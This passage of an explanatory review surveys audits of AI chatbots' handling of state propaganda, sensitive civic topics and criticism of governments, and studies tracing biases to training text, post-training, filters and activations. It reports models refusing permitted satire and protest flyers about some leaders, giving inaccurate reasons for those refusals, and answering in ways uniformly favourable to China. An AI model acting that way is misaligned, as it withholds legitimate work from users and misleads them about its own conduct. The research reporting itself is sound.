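Overall, 18 percent of responses cited Russian sources. ChatGPT cited the most, and nearly three times as many for malicious questions as for neutral ones. Grok cited about the same number for each type of question. Gemini cited the fewest, and sometimes showed a safety notice instead of answering a leading or malicious question. Language made little difference. Russian sources appeared in 9 of 60 responses each in French and German, and in 12 of 60 each in Spanish and Italian.

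Some of the sources were hard to recognise. When asked in Italian, Spanish and German for a list of Ukrainian war crimes, ChatGPT each time cited the same English article, which an Azerbaijani website had reposted from RT. Only two links in the audit led to the Pravda network, which had been prominent in NewsGuard's report.

State media may also be easy to cite because they are free. *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026), from the Washington think tank FDD, points out that many leading newspapers have paywalls or block the software that collects text for AI companies, while state outlets from Russia, China, Turkey and Qatar do neither.

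### The larger audit

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, reached a much more reassuring result. Their software samples documented Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news reports about Ukraine, and generates questions from both. They put 6,000 questions to five leading models and collected nearly 90,000 responses, or about three per question and model. They then measured how often a response:

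- repeated an argument that matches a documented Kremlin narrative
- presented the Kremlin's view of events without correcting it
- cited a website known to spread Kremlin propaganda

Under 10 percent of responses to questions drawn from propaganda matched the Kremlin's narratives, and the rate was lower for questions drawn from the news. Responses that included the Kremlin's view challenged it more than half the time. Models sometimes cited the Pravda network but cited reliable news sources far more often.

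Which chatbot did best depended on the measure. Gemini didn't cite Kremlin sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin's view, and ChatGPT rarely repeated Kremlin arguments. ChatGPT had done badly in ISD's audit, citing the most Russian sources, but that audit used a different measure, and the companies may also have changed their products between the audits.

An automated run of this size probably used APIs. If so, it had the repetition that manual audits lack, but it didn't test the apps' own prompts and filters.

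### Why the rates differ

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), an article about their findings, Greene and Shapiro write that earlier work overstated the problem mainly because it lacked scale. That can't be the whole explanation, because a small sample makes an estimate less precise but doesn't push it up. If ISD had asked its 15 questions a thousand times each, the rate might well have stayed near 18 percent. The rate depends more on which questions the auditors choose and what they count.

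| Audit | Questions | What counts | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NewsGuard, 2025 | Related to claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the network's arguments | About 33% |
| ISD, 2025 | 15, two thirds of them leading or malicious | Citing a Russian state-linked source | 18% |
| NPR and NewsGuard, 2026 | 30, on 15 false stories from Russia, China and Iran | Failing to debunk the story fully | About 25% |
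| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | 6,000, from propaganda and news | Matching a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

ISD gave equal weight to its three types of question, although few users ask a chatbot for evidence that refugees are plotting terrorist attacks. If 90 percent of the questions had been neutral and 5 percent had been of each other type, the rate would have been 12 percent (0.90 × 11 + 0.05 × 18 + 0.05 × 24). Question type explains part of the gap, but no mix of the three types could bring the rate below the 11 percent for neutral questions. The uncertainty range for that figure would be roughly 6 to 19 percent if all 100 neutral responses were independent, but they weren't, because they came from only five questions in translation.

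The choice of topics also affects how often chatbots cite Russian state-linked sources. Nearly a quarter of responses about military recruitment cited one, while questions about refugees produced the fewest such citations. A set of questions drawn from general news about Ukraine would include many subjects on which Russian outlets offer little material.

The rest of the gap is probably due to differences in what is counted. If a chatbot quotes an RT story about conscription and explains why it is false, ISD's method counts the response, but Greene and Shapiro's measure of matching narratives doesn't. The reverse is true if the chatbot repeats the story without citing a source. Counting responses rather than links also makes a rare source look common. If every answer had ten links and each link had a 2 percent chance of leading to a Russian state-linked site, about 18 percent of answers would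 contain at least one such link (1 − 0.98¹⁰).

Both units are valid. The European Union has sanctioned several of the outlets that ISD found, so citing one of those raises a legal question even if the answer refutes the article. Nilsson-Julien (2026) reported in *AI chatbots citing Russian propaganda sourced from EU-sanctioned outlet* that such citations were still appearing in July 2026. Greene and Shapiro's measure more directly shows whether chatbots pass on the Kremlin's arguments, and their rate for questions drawn from news is the better guide to ordinary use.

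NPR and NewsGuard took 15 recent false stories and wrote a neutral and a leading question about each. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Six chatbots with web access debunked the stories about three quarters of the time. A response counted as a debunking only if it challenged the story at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. For comparison, NPR also ran the same questions through search engines.

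The chatbots left a false story entirely unchallenged less often than the search engines did, counting a search as a failure when its only relevant results were false reports. AI summaries at the top of search results did worse than either. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the failed responses gave useful context. Some failed responses contained warnings, but where most readers would miss them. Meta AI attributed a false story about Ukrainian soldiers to the French magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it, and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

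All these audits look for false claims or suspect sources, so they can miss framing that contains neither. *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* (2026) compared features of models' texts about the war, such as emotional manipulation and the choice of place names. It found that each model had its own leanings, which held across prompts and which standard measures of factual accuracy did not detect.

### Rights and institutions in 15 countries

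In *Evaluating Free AI Chatbots on Civic and Human-Rights Topics*, Dragomir, Autheman and colleagues (2026) mainly study what chatbots leave out. During 2025 they asked the free versions of eight chatbots, in English and local languages, for short descriptions of 30 sensitive topics in 15 countries, including caste in India, elections in Egypt and secularism in France. One group of experts wrote a reference paragraph on each topic, and a different group used it as background while scoring the chatbots from 1 to 5 on neutrality, factuality, balance and tone.

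The chatbots scored well on neutrality and tone almost everywhere, but less consistently on factuality and balance. Their descriptions of institutions were mostly sound, but they often left out the events that make an issue controversial. On Romanian healthcare, for instance, they described low spending and staff shortages but largely omitted a series of hospital fires. On French secularism, they often mentioned debates about headscarves without naming the laws of 2004, 2010 and 2021. On West Papua, they tended to refer to "long-standing tensions" and say less about alleged abuses by Indonesian security forces. Such descriptions define the problem more mildly, even though they contain no false statements.

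Grok had the highest overall score (4.59), followed by Gemini (4.35), ChatGPT (4.10) and Perplexity (4.03). The one Chinese chatbot, DeepSeek (3.78), scored below these four but slightly above another American chatbot, Meta AI (3.63). Grok's first place is compatible with its being the outlier in the Swedish election study, because writing a short neutral description is a different task from writing an essay about a policy proposal, and the experts here scored quality rather than political position.

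The overall score is the unweighted average of the four dimensions, which favours bland answers. A text that scores 5 for neutrality and tone but 3 for factuality and balance gets 4.0, the same as a text that scores 4 on all four.

Dragomir and colleagues conclude that chatbots serve the United Kingdom, Spain, Canada and Japan better than Indonesia, Argentina and Peru, and may reinforce existing inequalities in information. Their scores only partly support this, because Brazil and Egypt are also among the five countries with overall averages above 4.10. Human rights organisations have documented the persecution of gay and transgender people in Egypt for decades, and chatbots described it in detail. The amount of documentation may therefore matter more than a country's wealth or region.

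The gap between the countries with the best and worst scores is also only about half a point, and different experts scored different countries. Much of the gap could come from a strict panel in Argentina and a lenient one in Britain. The study gives no figure for agreement between raters, so readers can't judge how likely that is. Comparisons between chatbots are more reliable, since the same panels presumably scored all eight.

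The study doesn't report separate scores for each language, but another audit suggests that such scores would be useful. Greene, Shapiro and partners at the University of Pennsylvania tested models' answers about who could vote in the 2026 American elections, and when, where and how. Every major commercial model did much worse in Spanish than in English.

### Willingness to criticise leaders

In its July 2026 report, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, compared models' willingness to criticise governments. The researchers used APIs, switched off the hosting companies' safety filters and wrote their own system prompt, which told the models to follow instructions exactly. The results therefore describe the models underneath many products, not the public apps. An Associated Press story published by ABC News, *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online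 speech* (2026), nevertheless described the tested systems as chatbots.

The Board chose five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place, it picked four targets, such as a named leader and the government as a whole. It sent ten models seven requests about each target, repeating each request five times, all in English from an Australian address. Excluding technical failures, it collected 13,524 responses.

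The gap in refusal rates between the two groups (34 percent against 14 percent) comes from two of these requests, one for a protest flyer and one for a satirical limerick. After adjusting for differences between models, places and targets, the odds of refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive places, with a confidence interval from 2.8 to 27. The interval is wide partly because the comparison includes only ten places. The average also combines very different models.

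| Model | Refusals, permissive places | Refusals, restrictive places |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 7% | 35% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23% | 24% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 0% | 0% |

The models' explanations for refusing were unreliable. Claude Sonnet wrote that it couldn't produce a flyer against Xi Jinping "or any other political leader", but it produced flyers against Donald Trump and King Charles III every time. Gemini 3 Pro sometimes cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, which doesn't apply to a user in Australia.

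Restrictive laws don't predict refusals perfectly. Gemini 3 Pro and Llama wrote every requested flyer against Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, but mostly refused to write flyers against the kings of Thailand and Cambodia. Taiwan had the fifth-highest refusal rate despite its strong protections for free speech. Claude Sonnet refused 47.5 percent of the requests about Taiwan, compared with 7.5 percent for the other permissive places. DeepSeek V3.2 probably showed a similar difference, refusing 25 percent for Taiwan and 2.6 percent for the others. The report lists those figures under Gemini 3 Flash, but they match its other results only if the labels of the DeepSeek and Gemini rows are swapped.

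Three further requests asked for a yes or no opinion on whether a government was doing a good job, deserved support or gave people good reasons to protest. The chatbots refused 41 percent of these requests for each group of places. All 60 of DeepSeek V3.2's answers were favourable to China's authorities, as were 84 percent of DeepSeek R1's 56 answers and 2 percent of Grok's 60.

The Board's scoring makes some other answers look more favourable to governments than they were. A "no" to the question about protest counts as favourable, but 57 percent of the "no" answers about restrictive places mentioned risk in their reasoning, compared with 12 percent of those about permissive places. An answer that warns the user about arrest therefore gets the same score as one that praises the government. This can't explain DeepSeek V3.2's record on China, because its answers were also favourable on performance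 and support.

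## Tests of where the differences come from

A model's country of origin can affect its training text, post-training, legal duties, filters and target market, so a difference between Chinese and American models doesn't show which of these factors caused it. Researchers can narrow down the cause by changing one factor while holding the rest constant, or by finding a case in which a company has done so.

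### State media in the training text

Waight and colleagues studied the training text in six studies published together in *Nature*. They first looked for Chinese state media in CulturaX, an open collection of multilingual web text that developers use for pretraining. They compared its Chinese documents with scripted news, which the state writes for newspapers to carry, and with articles from the Communist Party's app Xuexi Qiangguo. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64 percent, shared enough five-word sequences to count as a match, which is 41 times the share that comes from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, up to 24 percent matched.

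Only about 12 percent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, according to UC San Diego's *Governments May Shape What AI Chatbots Say by Shaping the Web*, so a developer who blocked those sites would still collect most of the text.

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the second study tested what their models had memorised. The researchers chose 2,000 distinctive phrases, half from state media and half from general web text, and gave each model the first half of each phrase to continue. An ending counted as a match if turning it into the real one took edits amounting to less than 0.4 of its length, according to *Memorization Evidence*, a page on the project's website. The models completed 3 to 10 percent of the state media phrases, a rate at least as high as for general text. This suggests that the companies trained on such material, but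 doesn't show how much of it they used.

Newer models completed more phrases, but the test was also easier for them because they could write up to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 64, and a match anywhere in the reply counted.

In the third study, an experiment, researchers gave separate copies of Llama-2-13b, an open-weight model from Meta, additional pretraining on scripted news, other state-controlled news or general Chinese web text. A judge then compared each copy's answers about Chinese politics with those of a version without the additional pretraining. After only 6,400 scripted documents, the copy trained on scripted news gave the more favourable answer in about 80 percent of comparisons, where 50 percent would mean no difference.

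General Chinese text also made the answers more favourable, but less so than state-controlled news, and scripted news had the largest effect. Waight and colleagues controlled which text each copy received, so this ordering is good evidence that the content matters, not just the language. *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses* reports that the effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those with similar writing systems, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

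The researchers give an example in their Good Authority article, *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model said it was, while the retrained model said China was a democracy. The researchers also warn that recently added documents influence a model more than older ones, so a few thousand articles at the end of training may affect a model far more than the same articles scattered among billions of others. The experiment therefore shows that state media can shift a model's answers, but not how much it has shifted those of GPT or Claude.

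The fourth and fifth studies asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine people compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers without knowing which language each came from. On China, they judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3 percent of the time, while on other subjects the rate was no different from chance. Other tests used models as judges, with GPT-4o judging the GPT models and Claude Opus judging the Claude models. In those tests, the figure for China ranged from 68.8 percent for Claude Sonnet to 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, as Fortune reported. *Model Audit* reran the test on nine newer models with a panel of six judges, and all nine models were again more favourable in Chinese.

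These audits test the effect of prompt language experimentally, because the researchers varied the language and kept the question the same. They provide only correlational evidence about the effect of training text, which the researchers did not vary. Answers might also differ because a model uses the prompt language to guess who is asking, as Ozerov suspected.

The sixth study covers 37 countries, each home to most of the world's speakers of its national language. This criterion excludes languages such as Spanish and Arabic. Each model answered about 135 questions per country in both English and the national language. The less free a country's press, the more the answers in its language favoured the people in power, compared with the answers in English. In the freest countries, the answers differed little between the two languages. The pattern held when the researchers repeated the test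 with GPT-5.5.

Waight and colleagues call this result correlational. Countries with little press freedom may also have less text online, or different conventions for writing about leaders, and either could affect the answers. Refusals add some uncertainty to the newer results because *Cross-National Audit*, like *Model Audit*, leaves out refused questions. These made up 33.6 percent of the total for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

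### DeepSeek in both languages

The six studies mostly explain why a model's answers change with the language. They say much less about why two models differ in the same language. *Cross-Model Audit* measures that difference by treating each model in each language as a player in a tournament. Judges pick the more favourable of two answers about a country, and a Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rank chess players, turns the wins into strengths:

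odds that i beats j = e^(strength of i − strength of j)

DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most pro-China model in both languages. It would rank as more pro-China than an average entry in about 98 percent of comparisons, or odds of about 40 to 1. The largest language effect in the original audit, 88.2 percent for Claude Opus, corresponds to odds of about 7.5 to 1. The two tests used different models and judges, but the difference in odds is large enough to suggest that for DeepSeek the developer matters more than the prompt language. Extra Chinese text in pretraining could still contribute, since the Llama experiment showed that its effects spread to other languages.

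### Base models and their chat versions

A base model has gone through only pretraining, and its chat version has also gone through post-training. Comparing the two isolates the effect of post-training, because both have the same developer and pretraining text.

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven such pairs of small open-weight models, four of them Chinese. They wrote scenarios about incidents between two countries, such as one shooting down a military aircraft that had entered its airspace, and filled in different country names. The model chose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers swapped the order of the countries and read the probabilities the model gave to the two answers:

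score = ln P(answer that favours China) − ln P(answer that favours the other country)

The table shows the Chinese models' scores in English. A score of zero means even odds, +1 means odds of 2.7 to 1 in China's favour, and +3 means about 20 to 1.

| Model | Base | Chat | Shift |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 (Alibaba) | −0.15 | +2.91 | +3.06 |
| GLM 4 (Zhipu) | −1.47 | −0.10 | +1.36 |
| Baichuan 2 (Baichuan) | −0.25 | +0.17 | +0.42 |
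| Yi 1.5 (01.AI) | −0.47 | −0.72 | −0.25 |

The three Western models, Mistral, Llama and Gemma, moved against China by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven pairs therefore moved towards the developer's side. Bladon and Bent conclude that geopolitical bias comes from post-training.

Qwen supports this conclusion well, but the other pairs support it less. Apart from GLM, every base model already scored slightly below zero. If post-training only made models answer multiple-choice questions more decisively, their scores would move further from zero in the same direction. That could explain the shifts of all three Western models and Yi, but not that of Qwen, whose score changed sign. GLM is a doubtful case because its base model's unusual scores suggest that it may already have been trained on some post-training data. The average shift towards the developer's side is statistically significant with GLM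 included (p = 0.032), but not without it (p of about 0.07).

Qwen's lean also appeared with invented countries. The model favoured the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong most and the English-sounding Bretherland least, so memorised facts about real countries can't be the whole explanation. Telling Qwen to answer neutrally removed a little under half of the lean. But when Qwen wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before choosing, it picked China about as often as the other country, and its score fell to +0.84. The lean in ordinary written answers may therefore be much smaller than the headline figure. The scenarios leave out Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tiananmen, where differences between Chinese and Western models tend to be large.

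Post-training moved models from different countries in the same direction on American politics. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) gave US election survey questions to base and chat versions of Llama (United States), Qwen (China) and Falcon (United Arab Emirates). The base models were mostly near the American centre, while all three chat versions were close to strong Democrats. The chat versions' answers were also more consistent across issues.

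Post-training can make models more neutral too. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, the share of neutral answers rose from 3.1 to 22.1 percent for Gemma, from 0 to 11.4 percent for Llama and from 5.1 to 16.2 percent for Qwen.

*What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) examined several open datasets, including those behind the American model OLMo 3, and found that political documents leaned the same way in the pretraining and post-training data. The strength of the lean differed on some issues. Post-training may therefore bring out a lean that the base model already had but that a multiple-choice test didn't detect.

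In Bladon and Bent's data, all seven base models moved towards China when the prompt was in Chinese, by 0.06 to 0.81. Post-training can't have caused this shift, but the wording of the Chinese prompts may have caused it, because Claude translated them in the style of the state news agency Xinhua.

### Downloaded models and hosted apps

Comparing an open-weight model run locally with the company's own app separates what is in the weights (the numbers the model learned) from what the company adds. *R1dacted* (2025) did this with Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The downloaded model censored very little, but the official web chat was much stricter. Filters outside the model can affect API users too. In *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), which tested models on questions about Taiwan's sovereignty, Qwen3 Max returned server errors on sensitive prompts, which suggests that something blocked them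 before they reached the model.

DeepSeek R1 has restrictions in both its app and its weights. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) reports that filters in the app interrupt or overwrite answers. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* cites research in which the censorship in the weights carried over to smaller models trained to imitate R1.

Because R1's weights are public, outside groups have also edited them and compared the model before and after. *Six misconceptions* describes one group that removed the parameters most associated with censorship. The group reported that the edited model answered sensitive questions without refusing and kept most of its performance on other tasks. A documented edit like this is a cleaner test than comparing two official releases, which usually differ in many undocumented ways.

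*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) counted words related to the prompt in R1's written reasoning and in its final answers, using the 99 subjects on which it found the most censorship. For nearly all of them, the reasoning contained far more of these words than the final answer. The paper treats this as evidence that the censorship is part of how the model generates text. But reasoning often restates the question, so the same count on harmless subjects would be a useful control.

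### Frames in the model's activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes in each layer as it processes a text. Researchers can use them to look for differences that don't depend on how a judge scores an answer.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the Qwen2.5 base model to reproduce the chat version's activations on harmless text. The activations also matched on other subjects but diverged on politically sensitive prompts about China. The same procedure on a pair of Llama 2 models produced no such divergence. These results are consistent with Qwen's post-training having specifically changed how the model handles those subjects, but they don't show that Alibaba intended the change.

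*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) compares Qwen3-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A crosscoder is a program that learns to describe two models' activations as combinations of features, which are directions in activation space. The version used in the paper reserves some features for each model and shares the rest. The features reserved for Qwen included one for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party and narrower ones for Taiwan and Hong Kong. Those reserved for Llama included one for American exceptionalism.

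To test what a feature does, they steered the model by adding the feature to its activations:

new activation = old activation + strength × feature direction

Qwen normally refused a prompt about Tiananmen Square. Turning up the Party feature made it write something close to propaganda, while turning the feature down produced a more truthful answer. Turning up the other feature made Llama assert American superiority. On 30 prompts for each feature, steering had a strong effect on the feature's own model and almost none on the other model.

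The Tiananmen result shows what a refusal alone can't, that Qwen had learned at least some of the relevant facts, so a lack of training text doesn't explain why it didn't answer. Steering the model by turning up a feature also changes the answer without changing the prompt or the weights, which is stronger evidence about mechanism than a correlation between outputs. But it doesn't show how much that feature contributes to ordinary answers.

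The method also doesn't show where a feature came from. Both models had been through post-training, and Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about origins. They were looking for ideological features because earlier work had suggested them, and most of the features specific to one model had no meaningful effect on behaviour. They found the Party feature in all five training runs of the crosscoder, but the American one in only four. They also found a Party feature in a DeepSeek model, but that model is a version of Qwen3-8B, so the finding isn't an independent replication.

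*Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) found that a simple classifier could identify political leaning from activations in one part of Llama-3.1-8B with 90 percent accuracy. Steering directions calculated from English text also shifted the answers in Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French. This suggests that the model represents political leaning similarly in all these languages, so it could answer differently in Turkish without having a separate Turkish ideology.

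Asghari and Nenno (2025) did the work closest to framing in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Socio-Political Frames in Language Models*. They studied two frames that the linguist George Lakoff connects with conservative and liberal politics, the "strict father" and the "nurturing parent". They gave Llama-3-8B a sentence naming one of the frames, replaced the name's activations with noise, and then restored the original activations one position at a time. Restoring them in the early layers at the frame's name, or in the later layers at the end of the prompt, brought back the right completion.

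A classifier that used only one of the 4,096 numbers in a middle layer recognised texts with each frame, with F1 scores of 0.81 and 0.88 on new texts. But it had only about 39 texts per group, a fifth of them held back for testing. It compared each frame only with stories about other subjects, not with the other frame, so it could have learned to recognise words such as "father" or "care" rather than the frame itself. The study did not compare countries.

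### Weighing the explanations

The best explanation for why American models become more favourable to China in Chinese is that they share Chinese training text. OpenAI and Anthropic have no obvious legal or commercial reason to train for that shift. Shared text would also explain why Guey and colleagues found that Mandarin moved all 11 of their models towards China while Portuguese had little effect. *Clash of Languages* likewise found similar language patterns across models. The main rival explanation is that models adapt to a presumed Chinese user, as Ozerov's test suggests some do. Both could contribute, since a model can learn what Chinese readers expect only from its training text.

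Shared text does not easily explain why Chinese models differ from one another. Alibaba and 01.AI can draw on much the same Chinese web, yet in Bladon and Bent's test Alibaba's Qwen was strongly favourable to China and 01.AI's Yi was slightly unfavourable. Ozerov found similar variety among newer models. These differences point to each developer's choices in selecting data and in post-training. The choices needn't be political. Bladon and Bent note that training a model to be helpful or to refuse less often could, as a side effect, change how favourable it is to different countries.

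Legal duties alone can't explain that variety either, because the same Chinese rules apply to all these companies. Legal duties better explain refusals and filters. According to *Position* (2026), about half of the prompts that China's regulator reportedly requires models to refuse concern political ideology and criticism of the Party. A company can enforce such refusals with a filter, post-training, or both.

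Law therefore affects models partly through developers' choices, and comparing finished models can't fully separate the two influences. Bladon and Bent suggest testing a model after each stage of post-training, but the developers of the models they tested don't disclose enough about those stages for outsiders to do this.
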